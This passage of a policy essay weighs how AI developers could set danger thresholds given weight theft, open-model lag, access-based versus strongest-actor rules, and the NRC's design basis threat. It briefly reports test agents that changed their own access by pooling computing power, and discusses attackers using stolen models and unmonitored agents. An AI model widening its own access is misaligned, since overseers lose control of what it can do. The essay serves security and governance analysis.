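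A thief's advantage could be larger than the table suggests. Raschka compares public releases and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a thief could take before release. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a 93-day lag between public releases would give the thief a lead of about six months. Open models may also look better on tests than in use. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected this of an earlier Kimi model and guessed that it was six months behind. He added that the months are "denser now", meaning each one contains more progress than it used to.

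However, AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Someone choosing between a stolen model and a free one would put the same effort into either.

It might seem to follow that a developer can raise its danger threshold because open models are so close behind. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose a closed model scores $S$, the best open model scores $S - \ell$, and an attacker who has either one gains $g$ and needs a capability of $D$. Theft makes a new catastrophe possible only if the stolen model is good enough and the free one isn't:

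$$D - g \le S < D - g + \ell.$$

In the invented example, a thief who faces no monitoring needs $D = 8$ and gains $g = 2.5$. With $\ell = 0.8$, theft adds danger only for models that score between 5.5 and 6.3. The danger threshold for theft is still 5.5, because no open model has reached that score when a closed model first does. Open models limit how long a theft matters, so the developer has a reason to stop worrying about an old model but not about its newest one.

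Those few months can be valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks without human help, only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open model with strong abilities of the same kind, arrived five months later. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April, the defenders could have lost much of their head start.

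Any rule that relies on the lag would need frequent updating. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. A few weeks later, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind.

### Counting those who can reach the model

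The main alternative to the strongest-actor rule bases the threshold on the actors who can access the model in the deployment the developer is considering. The upper edge is still the lowest value of $D_i - g_i$, but only among the set $A$ of those actors.

The strongest-actor rule puts every actor in $A$. Adding an actor can lower the upper edge but never raise it, so the access-based rule always gives a threshold at least as high as the strongest-actor rule does. The deployed agent always belongs in $A$ because nobody can deny a model access to itself.

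Under this rule, a developer would test again before any change in access, such as offering a fine-tuning service, connecting an agent to the internet or moving the weights to another company's data centre. The Frontier Model Forum says developers often test before adding safeguards, after adding them, and as close to release as possible. Those tests are timed to the model's development, but access can change long after release.

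The access-based rule also rewards good security. If a threshold took every state's hackers into account no matter how well a company protected its weights, the company could spend heavily on security and still not be allowed to use a more capable model.

One objection is that security can fail without warning. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never learn that access has changed and never run the new tests. If the developer does find out, new tests come too late. Agents can also change their own access, as OpenAI's test agents did in July when they pooled their computing power.

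The access-based rule can survive this objection if it treats access that a developer can withdraw differently from access that it can't. A customer's account can be judged on present arrangements, because the company can close it. For the weights, the developer has to decide in advance and count anyone with a realistic chance of stealing them while the theft would still matter. If the chance of theft is $p$ a year and open models take $t$ years to catch up, the chance of a theft in that period is

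$$1 - (1-p)^t.$$

If $t$ is half a year, a 5% yearly chance of theft gives about a 2.5% chance over that period, and a 30% yearly chance gives about 16%. A developer might count the thief in the second case but not in the first.

Nobody has reliable figures for $p$, and a company would be tempted to choose a low one. A cruder version avoids the estimate by assuming that every attacker stronger than those the company has shown it can keep out will get the weights. A company that had demonstrated only RAND's SL3, which covers organised criminals, would then have to count state hacking agencies among the actors that will get the weights. This would address much of the worry about low figures, because the burden of proof would be on the company.

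### The two rules in three deployments

In the invented example, the lower edge is always 4, and the agent's upper edge is 6 while the developer monitors it. Under the strongest-actor rule, which assumes a thief has two years to improve the model, the upper edge falls to $8 - 2.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = 4.5$.

| Deployment | Upper edge, access-based rule | Width of the band | Upper edge, strongest-actor rule | Width of the band |
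|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research agent, strong security | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| The same agent, weak security | 5.25 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Open release | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose an internal research agent runs under security good enough to keep out even state attackers, and no employee acting alone can copy the weights. The access-based rule then makes the agent the reference actor, and the band lasts about eight and a half months. Under the strongest-actor rule, the band lasts about two months, and since a single release can improve a model by more than a doubling, the developer might skip it entirely. The developer would lose most of its chance to use AI for alignment research because the rule counts attackers that its security already keeps out.

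With weak security, theft becomes realistic, and both rules count the thief's elicitation effort. They differ only in how they treat time. The access-based figure assumes that a comparable open model appears within six months, during which new techniques add a quarter of a doubling, so the edge is $8 - 2.5 - 0.25 = 5.25$. The developer could raise the edge to 6 by improving its security, which would add about three months to the band, but only if nobody has taken the weights before then.

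An open release gives everyone access, so the rules lead to the same answer. The publisher can't shorten the two years on the grounds that other open models will catch up, because other publishers could say the same about its release. If each publisher relied on the next, none would take responsibility for what people did with its model in the second year. The threshold could be lower still, because people can run the published model as an unmonitored agent.

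Open release has benefits that the table leaves out. AISI points out that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself during the July break-in. But the same article reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing hacking risks covers certain closed models and apparently no open ones so far. Both rules would set the lowest threshold for open releases.

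### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

US nuclear regulators have faced a similar choice. Since 1979, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules have described a "design basis threat", the attackers whom a plant's security must be able to defeat with high assurance. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which updated the description after the attacks of September 11, 2001, includes attackers who are willing to die, have help from an insider, strike through several entrances at once, use vehicle bombs or attack computers. The exact number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret.

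The NRC chose the largest force that it believes private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against, rather than the strongest attacker in the world. Some members of the public argued that the plan should cover at least 19 attackers, the number who took part in the September 11 attacks. The NRC replied that official descriptions of those attacks differed, with one report describing four separate hijackings and the FBI counting a single act by four coordinated teams.

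Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, a company applying for a reactor licence need not provide special protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person" (FindLaw, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The NRC introduced the rule in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack plants in Florida, to make clear that private companies did not have to fight foreign armies.

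The NRC's design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, regardless of who they are or who sponsors them. The NRC insists that an attacker beyond that threat is not the same as an enemy of the state. AI developers could usefully copy this approach by stating the number of attackers, their budget and their access instead of writing "a criminal group", which could describe groups with very different capabilities.

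Excluding enemy states makes sense for a reactor because the armed forces are responsible for stopping them. An AI company that excluded states from its threshold would need a government to take the same responsibility for protecting its weights. The NRC also refuses to set a fixed boundary between the plant's duties and the government's. It expects guards to keep resisting a stronger force, though less effectively, while police and federal agencies respond. Their resistance may give help time to arrive, but delaying someone who is stealing weights achieves little if nobody notices the theft.

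The nuclear system also tests its defences. A 2005 law requires the NRC to stage a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012). A similar exercise would show which attackers an AI company could keep out, but three years is far too long between tests. At 129 days per doubling, the length of task the best models can complete would double more than eight times in that time.

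The comparison fails most seriously because attackers can use an AI model they already have to help steal a better one, and then use the stolen model to improve itself. Breaking into a nuclear plant doesn't make attackers any better at planning the next attack. A design basis threat for an AI company would therefore have to assume that attackers have the best model they could get, and the company would have to revise it whenever a better one became available. It would also have to assume that the company's own model might help the attackers, as the NRC already assumes a plant employee might.
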